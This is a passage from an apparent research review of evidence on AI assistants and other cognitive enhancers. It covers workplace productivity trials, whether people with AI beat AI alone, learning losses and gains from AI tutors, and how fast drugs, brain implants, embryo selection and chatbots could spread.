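Several workplace studies also found that weaker performers gain most. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company gave them an assistant that suggested replies. In a 2023 version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspected that the tool was passing on the best agents' habits to newer ones. The tool was an early GPT-3 system that the company introduced from autumn 2020, according to a set of notes on the paper, *Brynjolfsson, Li & Raymond — Generative AI at Work* (2026). Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, and Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang tested 444 professionals on writing tasks.

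Other studies found the opposite. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser, and Antonio Roldan studied students in a university debating competition. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written Python in code that developers posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site, from 2018 to 2024. The final version of their paper, *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), covers 160,097 developers.

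| Study | AI and date | Average effect | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agents (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | GPT-3, from 2020 | 15% more issues resolved per hour | Novices and the less skilled, by 30% to 34% |
| Professional writing (Noy and Zhang) | ChatGPT, 2023 | Quality up 0.45 SD, and faster work | Weaker writers |
| Consultants (Dell'Acqua and colleagues) | GPT-4, 2023 | 12% more tasks done, 25% faster | Weaker half, by 43% against 17% |
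| Argentine adults (Cruces and colleagues) | GPT-4.1, 2025 | 0.83 to 1.24 SD | The less educated |
| Kenyan entrepreneurs (Otis and colleagues) | GPT-4, 2023 | No clear change in revenue or profit | Stronger businesses; weaker ones lost |
| Debaters (Roldan) | 2024 or earlier | Better performance | Stronger debaters |
| Programmers (Daniotti and colleagues) | Tools up to 2024 | 3.6% more code contributions | Experienced developers |

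Current models are much more capable than any of these, so the averages probably understate what the same people would gain today.

The studies probably differ mainly in how much work is left once the assistant has answered. If its draft reply deserves 8 out of 10, someone who would have scored 4 alone gains 4 points by copying it, and someone who would have scored 7 gains 1. If it instead offers ten pieces of business advice, five that each add a point when followed and five that each subtract one, someone who follows five at random gains nothing on average, while someone who can recognise the good ones gains 5 points. Support agents and the participants in Argentina were closer to the first situation. The Kenyan entrepreneurs were closer to the second, because they had to choose which advice to follow and then carry it out.

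The review *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) fits this explanation. It classed tasks as simple or complex according to how much knowledge and context they need, how clear the goal is and how much their parts depend on one another. Novices tended to gain more than experienced workers on simple tasks, while results for complex tasks were mixed. More than 70% of the experiments used simple tasks, so the research may overstate how much AI narrows the gap between the two groups in ordinary jobs.

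Experienced workers may also gain less because they ignore more of the AI's suggestions. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, the weakest fifth of customer-service agents followed 39% of the suggestions and the strongest fifth followed 18%. With the tool, the weakest agents' average customer rating rose from 2.18 to 2.98, and the strongest agents' fell from 4.01 to 3.85. Chance probably explains part of these changes, as it may have for the best performers in the knapsack trial.

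The evidence on programmers conflicts. In three company trials with 4,867 developers, Zheyuan Cui and colleagues found that an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, and that less experienced developers gained most. Those trials assigned the assistant at random, whereas Daniotti and colleagues observed developers who chose whether to use AI. Senior developers who took up AI early may have differed from others in ways that also raised their output.

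Skill at using AI may also matter separately from skill at the work. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), 179 students at Texas A&M University studied a technical subject for three days, some using only the free version of ChatGPT and others using ordinary resources. The ability to write clear requests and check the answers predicted who gained from ChatGPT, while grades and prior knowledge did not. Students who lacked that ability gained little or did worse.

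### More code, but not as much more software

AI tools have advanced furthest in programming, and their effect on output is changing quickly. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that tools from early 2025 made experienced open-source developers take 19% longer over their tasks. In a second trial that began in August 2025, developers from the first trial were about 18% faster with AI, although the data were consistent with anything from a 38% speedup to a 9% slowdown. METR considers that estimate unreliable because many developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. The true speedup is therefore probably larger.

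In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software firm asked its engineers to use AI to double their number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code, within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the firm's developers, who used the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code. Their average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The study compared developers with colleagues who weren't using AI in the same months, and it attributes a 1.46-fold increase to AI. Heavy users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but this may be partly because productive people use AI more. The gain was similar for junior and senior engineers.

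The typical pull request nearly doubled in size, so the developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. But people could not check the code as fast as AI produced it. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a human comment fell from 39% to 21%, while AI reviewers came to cover 84%. Developers did not have to undo changes more often than before, though some faults take longer than a few months to appear. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

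Counting pull requests also doesn't show whether users get more software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers between 2022 and 2026 through three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Developers who had adopted all three produced about 17 times as many lines of code as similar developers a year earlier. They saved 2.8 times as many changes and made 2.5 times as many pull requests, but worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases. In four large app stores, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps did not. Either many of the extra apps were poor or users had not yet found them.

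Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by treating software as a chain in which each stage needs both AI output and human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one input is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, output is

(½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is the amount of AI-written code, H is human effort, and both start at 1. The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity (1 − 1/0.25). Doubling A while H stays the same raises output by 21%. Multiplying A by ten raises it by 25.9%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. After that, the only way to get more software is for people to spend more time reviewing and releasing it, or for AI to take over those stages too.

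### Person plus AI against AI alone

All these studies compared people who had AI with people who didn't. A person who does better with AI than without it may still do worse than the AI alone. Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a person working alone gets 60 right. With the AI's help, the person overrules ten of its correct answers and fixes five of its mistakes, so they get 75 right. The person has gained 15 points, but would have gained 20 by accepting every answer.

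In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people using AI with people alone and with AI alone. On average, people using AI did better than people alone by 0.64 SD, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 SD. The result depended on which was stronger, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). When the person was better than the AI, the combination beat the person alone by 0.46 SD. When the AI was better, adding the person lowered the result by 0.54 SD.

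Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, such as programs that classify images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which writes text and code, using AI agents to find papers and extract their results. In 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 SD. In the minority of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 SD worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, but dividing the work may not have been the cause. The review includes only peer-reviewed papers, which often test models that are out of date by the time of publication.

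The table gives three examples in which researchers measured all three scores.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis by physicians with GPT-4 (2024) | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Diagnosis by clinicians with a custom GPT | 75% | 90% | 82% to 85% |
| Programming problems designed to need both | 19% | 0.7% | 31% |

In a trial by Goh and colleagues, summarised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, physicians gained almost nothing from a tool that was right 92% of the time. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and the AI each made a diagnosis independently, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians gained 7 to 10 percentage points, but still did no better than the AI alone.

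Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, reanalysed 8,723 readings of chest X-rays and possible skin cancers and found the same ordering. In all six settings, clinicians with AI judged the cases better than clinicians without it, and the AI alone did better than both.

The programming example comes from *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025), which tested 45 people and five AI models on problems chosen because neither people nor AI could easily solve them alone. The result shows that such problems exist but doesn't measure how common they are. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did better than GPT-4o alone, and they improved even on questions that it could not solve by itself. In a small study at one hospital, *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, readers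 preferred explanations of end-of-life care that physicians had edited from an AI draft to those written by physicians or AI alone.

### What the person still contributes

AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The developer describes the task, leaves the agent to work and looks at the result.

The person contributes partly by defining the task. Experiments that test AI alone leave much of this out, because the researchers have already chosen a problem, gathered the information and written a clear question. In the Argentina experiment, the boss's email supplied these. A real café owner would first have to notice that something was wrong and find the relevant figures, and might know things about the customers that no report contains. AI-alone scores therefore overstate how well an AI would do without anyone directing it. In a December 2025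 report cited by Khosravi and Huo, employees of the AI company Anthropic used its assistant often but said they could fully delegate only 0% to 20% of their work. Newer models have probably raised that share.

The person also checks the answer, but this becomes less useful as the AI improves. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the person is right 60% of the time, and the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the person's. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the person is right in 27% of their disagreements. If the AI is right 95% of the time, this falls to 7%. The person then does better by accepting the AI's answer unless they have a particular reason to think it is wrong, such as information the AI lacks.

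The small rise in releases in the software studies may mean that people still do something essential that AI can't replace, or that they are slowing down a process AI could soon run from start to finish. The company that He and colleagues studied had already handed much of its code review to AI without an obvious loss of quality, which supports the second explanation, at least for code review. Demirer and colleagues expect the answer to depend partly on whether future models write code that needs less review.

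Whether using an AI assistant counts as augmentation depends on the definition. Engelbart included a person's tools, so by his standard someone with a good assistant is far more capable. Under Bostrom and Sandberg's definition, which covers only the mind, using an assistant may be closer to hiring a lawyer to get a better contract without learning any more law.

Both kinds of use appeared in the Argentine experiment. Among people who had asked the assistant for help with most of the task, Cruces and colleagues compared those who spent more time on the task than the typical participant with those who spent less. The two groups wrote equally good replies. On the follow-up questions without AI, the slower group scored 0.73 SD and the faster group scored 0.07 SD, about the same as less educated people who had never had the assistant. Participants chose how long to spend, so the slower group may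 have been more careful to begin with, although the difference remained after the researchers allowed for education, age and work experience.

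## What people can do unaided after learning with AI

People who ask an AI assistant to explain things have mostly learned at least as much as people without one, while those who have it produce the answers have usually learned less. The average effect in short experiments is a small gain in learning. Outside experiments, most students seem to use AI to finish their homework sooner, and the largest study so far links that to much lower exam scores.

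### Two opposite effects on learning

An AI assistant can act as a tutor. A student who gets stuck on a page about gene editing can ask it for a simpler explanation and then an example, instead of rereading the page or giving up, and so learn more in an hour of study.

The assistant can also do the work that would have taught the student something. Psychologists call relying on an outside aid to save mental effort, as with a shopping list or a calculator, cognitive offloading. It is often sensible, but recalling a fact or working out an answer strengthens memory more than reading it does, so a student who hands over that effort may learn less. Students can also misjudge their learning by how hard it feels, because practice that feels harder often produces longer-lasting learning.

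*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) combines both effects in a model of a student writing an essay. Reading and writing both build knowledge, but only the essay is graded. Suppose a student splits 30 minutes evenly between the two and learns one fact a minute from either, for a total of 30 facts. If AI explanations help the student learn 1.4 facts a minute from reading, the total rises to 36, with 21 from reading and 15 from writing.

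If the AI also writes the essay, the student could read for the whole 30 minutes and learn 42 facts. But the grade no longer depends on what the student knows, so a student who cares mainly about the grade might stop after 10 minutes, having learned 14.

### Experiments that found a loss

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) summarises a trial that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran with about 1,000 high-school maths students in Turkey. Students who could use a plain GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam without the chatbot. Students who used a version that gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better on the practice problems, and their exam scores were not detectably lower than those of students without AI.

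Adults can also learn less when they use AI. Judy Shen and Alex Tamkin asked professional programmers to learn an unfamiliar code library, some with an AI assistant and some without. The AI group scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards (0.74 SD) and was not significantly faster. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain its code did better than those who handed over the task. André Barcaui ran a study of 120 people that included a surprise test 45 days after they studied. Those who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way.

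*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading. In the first, Americans recruited online solved 12 fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the answers. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for those who never had it (a gap of 0.45 SD). They also skipped more problems (20% against 11%), which the researchers treat as a sign of lower persistence.

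That comparison was unfair to the AI group. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could reach three by copying its answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the AI group probably kept more people who were bad at fractions.

The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The gap shrank to 0.20 SD (71% versus 77%), and the difference in skipped problems could have been due to chance. Fan quotes a loss of about 0.42 SD from this research, but 0.20 is the better estimate for fractions.

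Most of the loss came from people who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the group without AI. The groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand. But people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have differed in other ways, such as how much effort they were willing to make. Nobody earned more for correct answers, and the final problems came minutes after the AI was taken away. The experiments are therefore better evidence about people's willingness to keep trying than about any lasting loss of skill.

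### Experiments that found a gain

Contractor and Reyes tested their model on 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen half could use any AI tool. Everyone then took a short test without help. About a week later, they took another test and wrote another essay, again without help. They had not known that more tests were coming.

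| Measure | Average without AI | Gain from access to AI | Gain in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test straight afterwards | 56.3% | 7.2 points | 0.28 |
| First essay, AI allowed for half the students | 5.5 out of 10 | 0.45 points | 0.34 |
| Test a week later | 50.0% | 3.9 points | 0.21 |
| Second essay, no AI for anyone | 4.5 out of 10 | 0.33 points | 0.24 |

The two gains a week later were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.08). The gain on the first test may be too high, because more students in the AI group broke the rules by looking things up. Excluding those who admitted this cuts the gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

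Students with AI spent slightly less of their time writing and slightly more reading and searching. In the chat logs, 61% of those who used it worked with it, mostly asking for explanations, and another 27% also had it do some of the work. Only 9% relied on it to do the work for them. This group's first essays were 1.5 SD better than those of students without AI, but their essays a week later were 0.14 SD worse. The model predicts this pattern, but the group had only about six students.

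Students also overestimate how much AI helps. Those who hadn't been allowed to use it guessed it would have raised their score on the second test by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the real effect.

A trial in Nigeria found a similar gain over a longer period. First-year senior secondary students spent six weeks in after-school English classes, where teachers guided them in using Microsoft Copilot, an assistant based on GPT-4. Students offered a place scored 0.23 SD higher in English than those who weren't. The comparison group had no extra class, so some of the gain may have come from the six extra weeks of English with a teacher.

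### Why the results differ

Contractor and Reyes compared their results with 14 other randomised experiments that gave learners AI and then tested them without it. The average gain was 0.19 SD (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). Results range from clear losses to large gains, and seem to depend mainly on whether the AI explained the material to learners or did the work for them.

The strongest evidence comes from six experiments that gave all learners the same AI but steered some of them, chosen at random, towards doing more of the thinking themselves. The table shows how much this changed their later test scores.

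| What the researchers added | Effect on later scores |
|---|---|
| Instructions telling the AI to withhold answers | 0.18 SD higher |
| A set sequence of prompts for learners to follow | 0.78 SD higher |
| A requirement to take notes | 0.13 to 0.14 SD higher |
| Written guidance on using AI well | 0.22 SD higher in one experiment, no gain in another |
| A tutor that guides learners step by step | No clear difference |

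These figures compare one way of using AI with another, so they don't show that AI is better than no AI. In the Turkish trial, withholding answers mainly prevented a loss.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, looked more closely at effort. In their experiment, 124 adults solved logic puzzles by putting six objects in order. Some of them could give up points to have the computer place an object correctly. The share of time they spent working alone before asking for help predicted how much they improved, but how often they asked did not. The sample was small, and people chose how long to try, so the result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

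Asking learners to do everything themselves can also fail. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students. Some received AI comments that only prompted them to reflect on their work, and they often did nothing in response. Students who received specific instructions had about three times the odds of revising.

The Middlebury students had a fixed period to study and little else to do, so AI couldn't shorten their studying by much. In ordinary life, students can stop when they finish, and many people use AI to finish sooner. An experiment with a fixed time limit therefore measures how much AI improves each minute of study, but misses the learning people lose by studying for fewer minutes.

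### AI as a private tutor

Good human tutoring raises test scores by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, but intensive programmes often cost several thousand dollars per student each year. An AI tutor that worked as well would be a large improvement because almost anyone could afford it.

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI tutoring using questions modelled on the GRE, an admissions test for American graduate schools. The 2,383 participants took a 27-question test of maths or verbal reasoning. They then spent an hour with a human tutor on a video call, with one of 13 AI tutors, or watching unrelated videos, before taking a second test with new questions.

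The AI groups gained 6.2 percentage points more than the video group, or one to two extra correct answers. They gained 0.6 points less than the people with human tutors, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.2 points less to 1.0 points more. The researchers had set the limit for equivalence at a gap of 4.1 points, so the AI and human tutors counted as equivalent. That limit is generous, because it is two thirds of the AI tutors' advantage over the videos. The trial could not establish equivalence for verbal reasoning alone.

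The cheapest AI tutor, Google's Gemma 4 31B, cost about 7 cents a session, compared with $75 for an hour with a human. The researchers calculate that each point of improvement cost 918 times less with Gemma. But they tested people immediately, so nobody knows how much either group remembered a month later. They also had no group that practised alone for the hour, which might have produced much of the same gain. Handshake AI paid for the study and ran it on its own platform.

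Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, tested which part of tutoring helps. They gave three practice problems to 400 adults who could not write an equation for the length of a fence. After each attempt, some people saw only the correct equation, some also read a standard explanation, and some read an AI explanation of their own mistake as well. The rest talked with a Socratic tutor, an AI that withheld the answer and asked questions until the person found it. For example, if someone left out a whole side of the fence because it had a gate, the tutor asked whether the gate took up the entire side.

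On harder versions of the practised problems, the Socratic group scored 0.24 SD higher than the people who had read explanations, a barely significant difference (p = 0.048). The Socratic group found the session less frustrating, although it took nearly twice as long. The trial doesn't show whether the other groups would have gained as much by spending that extra time on more problems. Explanations of a person's own mistake worked no better than the standard ones, and neither was reliably better than just seeing the answer. The Socratic group did no better on a question about a kind of fence they hadn't practised, or on one that combined several ideas, so the benefit was limited to what people had practised, as in the brain-training trials.

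The biggest difficulty may be getting students to talk to the tutor at all. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year randomised trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Some children who were behind in maths used the Khan Academy practice website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gives hints instead of answers, while others had their usual remedial lessons. The programme raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, about what one would expect from the website without AI.

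Nearly every child tried Khanmigo, but the typical child wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word replies or clicks on suggested questions, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The trial therefore gives little evidence of how well the tutor works for a child who uses it properly. The programme was still good value at about $15 per child a year, but mainly because it got children to practise.

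Tutors that step in after a mistake may avoid this problem. In a small follow-up in the same district, *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) found the most encouraging results when the AI was part of the practice routine. Even then, the gains on a delayed test were marginally significant and came mostly from material the students had practised.

### When students choose how to use AI

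Most students use ordinary chatbots, and nobody steers them towards hints. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked for the effects in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which students must solve by moving lines and points on the screen. If AI is changing how students work, trends for the two types should have diverged after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

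By late 2025, the time students spent on word problems had fallen relative to graph problems by 27% in college, 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no clear change among 10- and 11-year-olds. Students' speed showed no such change in supervised placement tests, where they could not use AI, so they had not simply become quicker at word problems.

They also seem to have remembered less. In supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25% relative to graph problems. For a student with a 70% chance of answering correctly, the chance would fall to about 64%. The true fall in the odds could be anywhere from 2% to 44%. In unsupervised tests the odds rose sharply, which is consistent with students using AI there. But the researchers could not see who had used it, and several of them work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

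The largest direct study of AI users, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), comes from a county in central China. It used 30 months of homework and exam scores for 26,811 students aged roughly 12 to 18, and compared the change in each AI user's scores after they began using AI with the change among students who never used it. Six months after students began using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher and they finished an assignment in about 45 minutes instead of 64, but their scores on monthly exams taken without AI were 20% lower.

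On university and high-school entrance exams, which cover several years of material, AI users scored about 7% lower on average. Those who had started at least two years earlier scored 18% lower on the university exam and 24% lower on the high-school exam. Few students started that early, so these larger figures come from a small and possibly unusual group.

The drop in monthly exam scores is about 0.7 SD in a typical subject, which would move an average student down to about the 24th percentile. Few changes in education have effects nearly that large, in either direction. AI may not have caused all of it, because the students chose whether to use AI and reported afterwards when they had started. Someone whose marks were already slipping for another reason might have turned to AI for help. Strömberg and colleagues reply that users and non-users had nearly identical scores before the users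 started, and that a fall this large almost never happened to non-users.

How students used the AI mattered. About 81% of users finished their homework so quickly that they had probably let the AI do it, and these students account for most of the loss. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users got similar exam scores. The loss after five months of use shrank from about 25% for students starting in early 2023 to 16% by June 2025, so students or teachers may be adapting.

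### Professionals who already have the skill

Experienced workers may forget parts of a job they have already learned. In an older example from aviation, pilots who fly highly automated aircraft lose some of the skills they rarely practise, particularly mental ones such as navigating and remembering procedures, according to research cited by Trattner (2026) in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*.

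The best-known medical example is a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. Doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Before their hospitals introduced the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it. If the rate fell because the doctors had become less careful or less skilled, they were missing adenomas in about 6 more patients out of every 100.

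As Trattner points out, a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the AI's effect from other changes over the same period. Clinics may have been busier, for example, or patients healthier. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the AI, then test all of them without it several months later. Even if the loss of skill is real, it matters mainly when the AI is unavailable or wrong, and the AI may prevent more missed adenomas than it causes.

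Some professionals, however, seem to learn from AI. Contractor and Reyes cite a trial by David Autor and colleagues in which, after using an AI drafting assistant, senior patent lawyers wrote better drafts without it, while junior lawyers did not improve. The senior lawyers may have known enough to see what was good about the assistant's drafts. In the Argentine office experiment, though, only the less educated participants did better on the follow-up questions after using AI.

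### Years of use and general intelligence

None of these studies randomly assigned people to use or avoid an ordinary chatbot for years. The Chinese data cover more than two years, but students chose whether to use AI. The two-year Tennessee trial used random assignment, but it tested a tutor that withheld answers and that most children rarely used. The studies that randomly assigned people to use a chatbot mostly tested them within a week. There is even less evidence on children under 12 or on adults who use AI every working day.

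None of the studies measured general intelligence (*g*). They tested school subjects, fractions, programming and puzzles. A gain in *g* seems unlikely based on the tutoring trials so far, because the trial that tested for benefits beyond the practised problems found none.

It is easier to imagine AI lowering IQ scores than raising them. An extra year of schooling raises scores by roughly one to five points, so a student who learns less each year because AI does the homework might end up with a lower score, even if *g* stayed the same. The Nordic countries that test conscripts could provide some of the first evidence, as children who were 12 when ChatGPT appeared will turn 18 in about 2028. Scores there began falling in the 1990s, long before ChatGPT, so researchers would have to look for a change in the existing trend.

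## How soon each route could reach most people

AI assistants are the only new method likely to reach most of the world's adults within ten years. Stimulant drugs are cheap but do little to improve thinking in rested people. Implants that improve thinking in healthy people are unlikely to go on sale before the 2050s. If IVF stays near its current rate, embryo selection would raise the average IQ of newborns by less than 0.1 points. Rapid progress in AI could make some of these methods available sooner, but it could also make their gains less useful by the time they arrive.

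### Four gates

A method can reach most people only if researchers show that it works in healthy people, the law lets someone sell it for that purpose, most people can afford it, and many choose to use it. The table shows where each method stands in December 2026.

| Method | Works in healthy people | Legal to sell for this use | Affordable | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iodised salt | Yes, where people lack iodine | Yes, and 124 countries required it in 2020 | Yes | 88% of the world in 2020 |
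| Schooling | Yes, 1 to 2 lasting IQ points a year | Yes | Where governments pay | Nearly all children start school |
| Brain-training apps | Only on the trained tasks | Yes | Yes | Tens of millions have signed up |
| Modafinil and methylphenidate | Slightly, and more when tired | No, only for illness | Yes | A few percent of adults |
| Current through the scalp | Slightly, on practised tasks | Partly, as consumer devices | In rich countries | No reliable count |
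| Memory implants | Untested | No | No | Trial patients |
| Movement and speech implants | No gain expected | No | No | Trial patients |
| Embryo selection | Predicted, but never measured in adults | In the US, but not in Britain, Germany or France | No, $6,000 to $50,000 plus IVF | Very few families |
| AI assistants | Yes, while in use | Yes | Yes, with a phone and internet access | Hundreds of millions |
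| AI tutors | On practised material | Yes | Yes | Few students use AI this way |

A method can pass these gates in any order, so one that spreads widely may not make anyone smarter. Companies sell brain-training apps and embryo scores that nobody has shown to raise adult intelligence, and over a hundred million people were using chatbots before researchers had run many good trials of them.

A low price isn't enough to make stimulant use widespread either. Jones and Newton (2024) report in *Prevalence of the use of prescription stimulants as "study drugs" by UK university students* that modafinil costs less than £0.50 a dose on the British black market. They pooled ten surveys of 4,997 students and found that 6.9% had ever taken modafinil, methylphenidate or dexamphetamine to improve their thinking. None of the surveys used a representative sample, and students may not admit to taking the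 drugs. When one researcher used indirect questions that better protect anonymity, the estimate rose from 3.7% to 7% with one method and 16.6% with another, which is still low given the price.

The drug's small benefit is a more likely reason for this than the law, because possessing modafinil without a prescription is legal in Britain. A drug with an obvious benefit could spread quickly. By 2024 about one in eight American adults had taken a GLP-1 drug for diabetes or weight loss, even though they were expensive and needed a prescription.

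Legal approval is harder to get for enhancement than for treatment, because regulators weigh a product's risks against the illness it relieves, and healthy people have no illness to relieve. Companies therefore bring products to market as treatments, as they did with modafinil for narcolepsy and headsets for depression. Neuralink is taking the same approach with its LINK trial for people with ALS. Healthy people can then get a pill or a headset on their own, but a brain implant requires a surgeon who is willing to operate.

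### How quickly earlier technologies spread

| Technology | Start | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Iodised salt | Nationwide US sales in 1924 | 88% of the world's people in 2020 |
| IVF | First baby in 1978 | 2% to 3% of US births |
| Cochlear implants | US approval in 1984 | About 1 million implants worldwide by 2022 |
| Laser eye surgery | US approval in 1995 | About 4% of US adults |
| AI chatbots | ChatGPT in November 2022 | 800 million people a week using ChatGPT by October 2025 |

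IVF has been available for 48 years, and most couples who use it have a strong reason to, since they can't easily conceive without it. Price explains part of its slow growth. In Denmark, where the public health service pays for treatment, the share of births from IVF is more than twice that in the United States. Even there, most couples who can conceive without IVF do so.

Cochlear implants are the best guide to how a brain implant might spread as a treatment. They restore a lost sense and insurers often cover them, yet fewer than one in ten eligible American adults has one. Some never hear of the option, and others don't want surgery.

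Laser eye surgery is a better guide to enhancement, because healthy adults pay for it themselves, usually more than $2,000 an eye. The operation takes minutes, and patients can notice the benefit within a day or two. After three decades, about 4% of American adults have had it. If a safe memory implant for healthy people went on sale in 2050 and spread at the same rate, about 4% of adults in rich countries would have one by 2080. That may be too high, because brain surgery is more frightening and would probably cost more, and the benefit would be harder to notice.

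Chatbots spread much faster because they needed no surgeons, clinics or new equipment. People already had phones and computers, and serving one more user costs a company little. The main expense still keeping people from using chatbots is an internet connection, which about a quarter of the world's people lack. The 800 million weekly users in 2025 equalled about 14% of the world's adults, so many people who could use a chatbot did not yet do so regularly.

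### What embryo selection could do by 2075

Suppose 3% of births come from IVF, half of those parents choose an embryo by its score for intelligence, and each chosen child gains 5.5 IQ points. The average for all newborns then rises by about 0.08 points (0.03 × 0.5 × 5.5). If failed transfers cut the gain per child to 3 points, the average rises by about 0.05.

Adults would gain even less for a long time. If parents began selecting at this rate in 2030, fewer than half of the people aged 18 to 80 in 2075 would have been born since then. The average adult's score that year would be about 0.04 points higher, a change too small for any survey to detect.

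The effect on the number of very able people is also modest. In a country with 3.6 million births a year, such as the United States, 54,000 of the children would come from selected embryos. About 5.1% of them would have an IQ above 130, instead of 2.3%, adding roughly 1,500 such people a year to the 82,000 who would be born anyway.

Parents would have to select embryos for about 64% of births, roughly 25 times the current IVF share, to match the 3.5 IQ points that iodised salt may have added to the American average. Eggs made from skin cells could allow larger gains per child. If 10% of parents used them in 2050 and their children gained 14 points each, the average newborn would gain 1.4 points. Those children would turn 25 in 2075. Use on that scale may come later than 2050, because regulators would probably want to follow the first children for years.

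### How earlier forecasts turned out

*Drugs Futures 2025?*, a 2005 report from the British government's Office of Science and Technology, tried to predict how people would use drugs twenty years later. It concluded that scientists would probably be able to make "a wide range of cognition enhancers", and suggested that healthy people's use of them might grow from a fringe practice into one as ordinary as drinking coffee.

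The project also published four scenarios for 2025, which it did not present as predictions. In the Office of Science and Technology's High Performance scenario, the drugs reach British offices from Asia around 2011, and Parliament legalises their controlled use at work in 2017. By August 2025, airline passengers feel safer with crews who have taken them. In reality, the main drugs are still modafinil and methylphenidate, which the project discussed in 2005, and no British law allows employers to supply them to improve performance.

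The drug industry's expectations were partly right. In a companion volume of *Drugs Futures 2025?*, Ragan surveyed 16 companies and received nine replies. None of the nine was enthusiastic about developing drugs for non-medical use, partly because regulators would demand an extremely high standard of safety. The companies expected healthy people to use drugs meant for patients instead, as happened with modafinil.

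They were too optimistic about the science. Some expected drugs that improve thinking in a range of illnesses to arrive in about ten years. Twenty years later, Keefe, Harvey and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Efficacy and safety of iclepertin for cognitive impairment associated with schizophrenia* that there was still no drug for the thinking problems that schizophrenia causes. Iclepertin, a leading candidate from the German company Boehringer Ingelheim, did no better than a placebo after six months in three trials with 1,840 adults, according to Fierce Biotech's *Boehringer's phase 3 schizophrenia program misses primary goal*. Ragan's companies had said that such failures happen partly because animal tests are poor at predicting what will improve human thinking.

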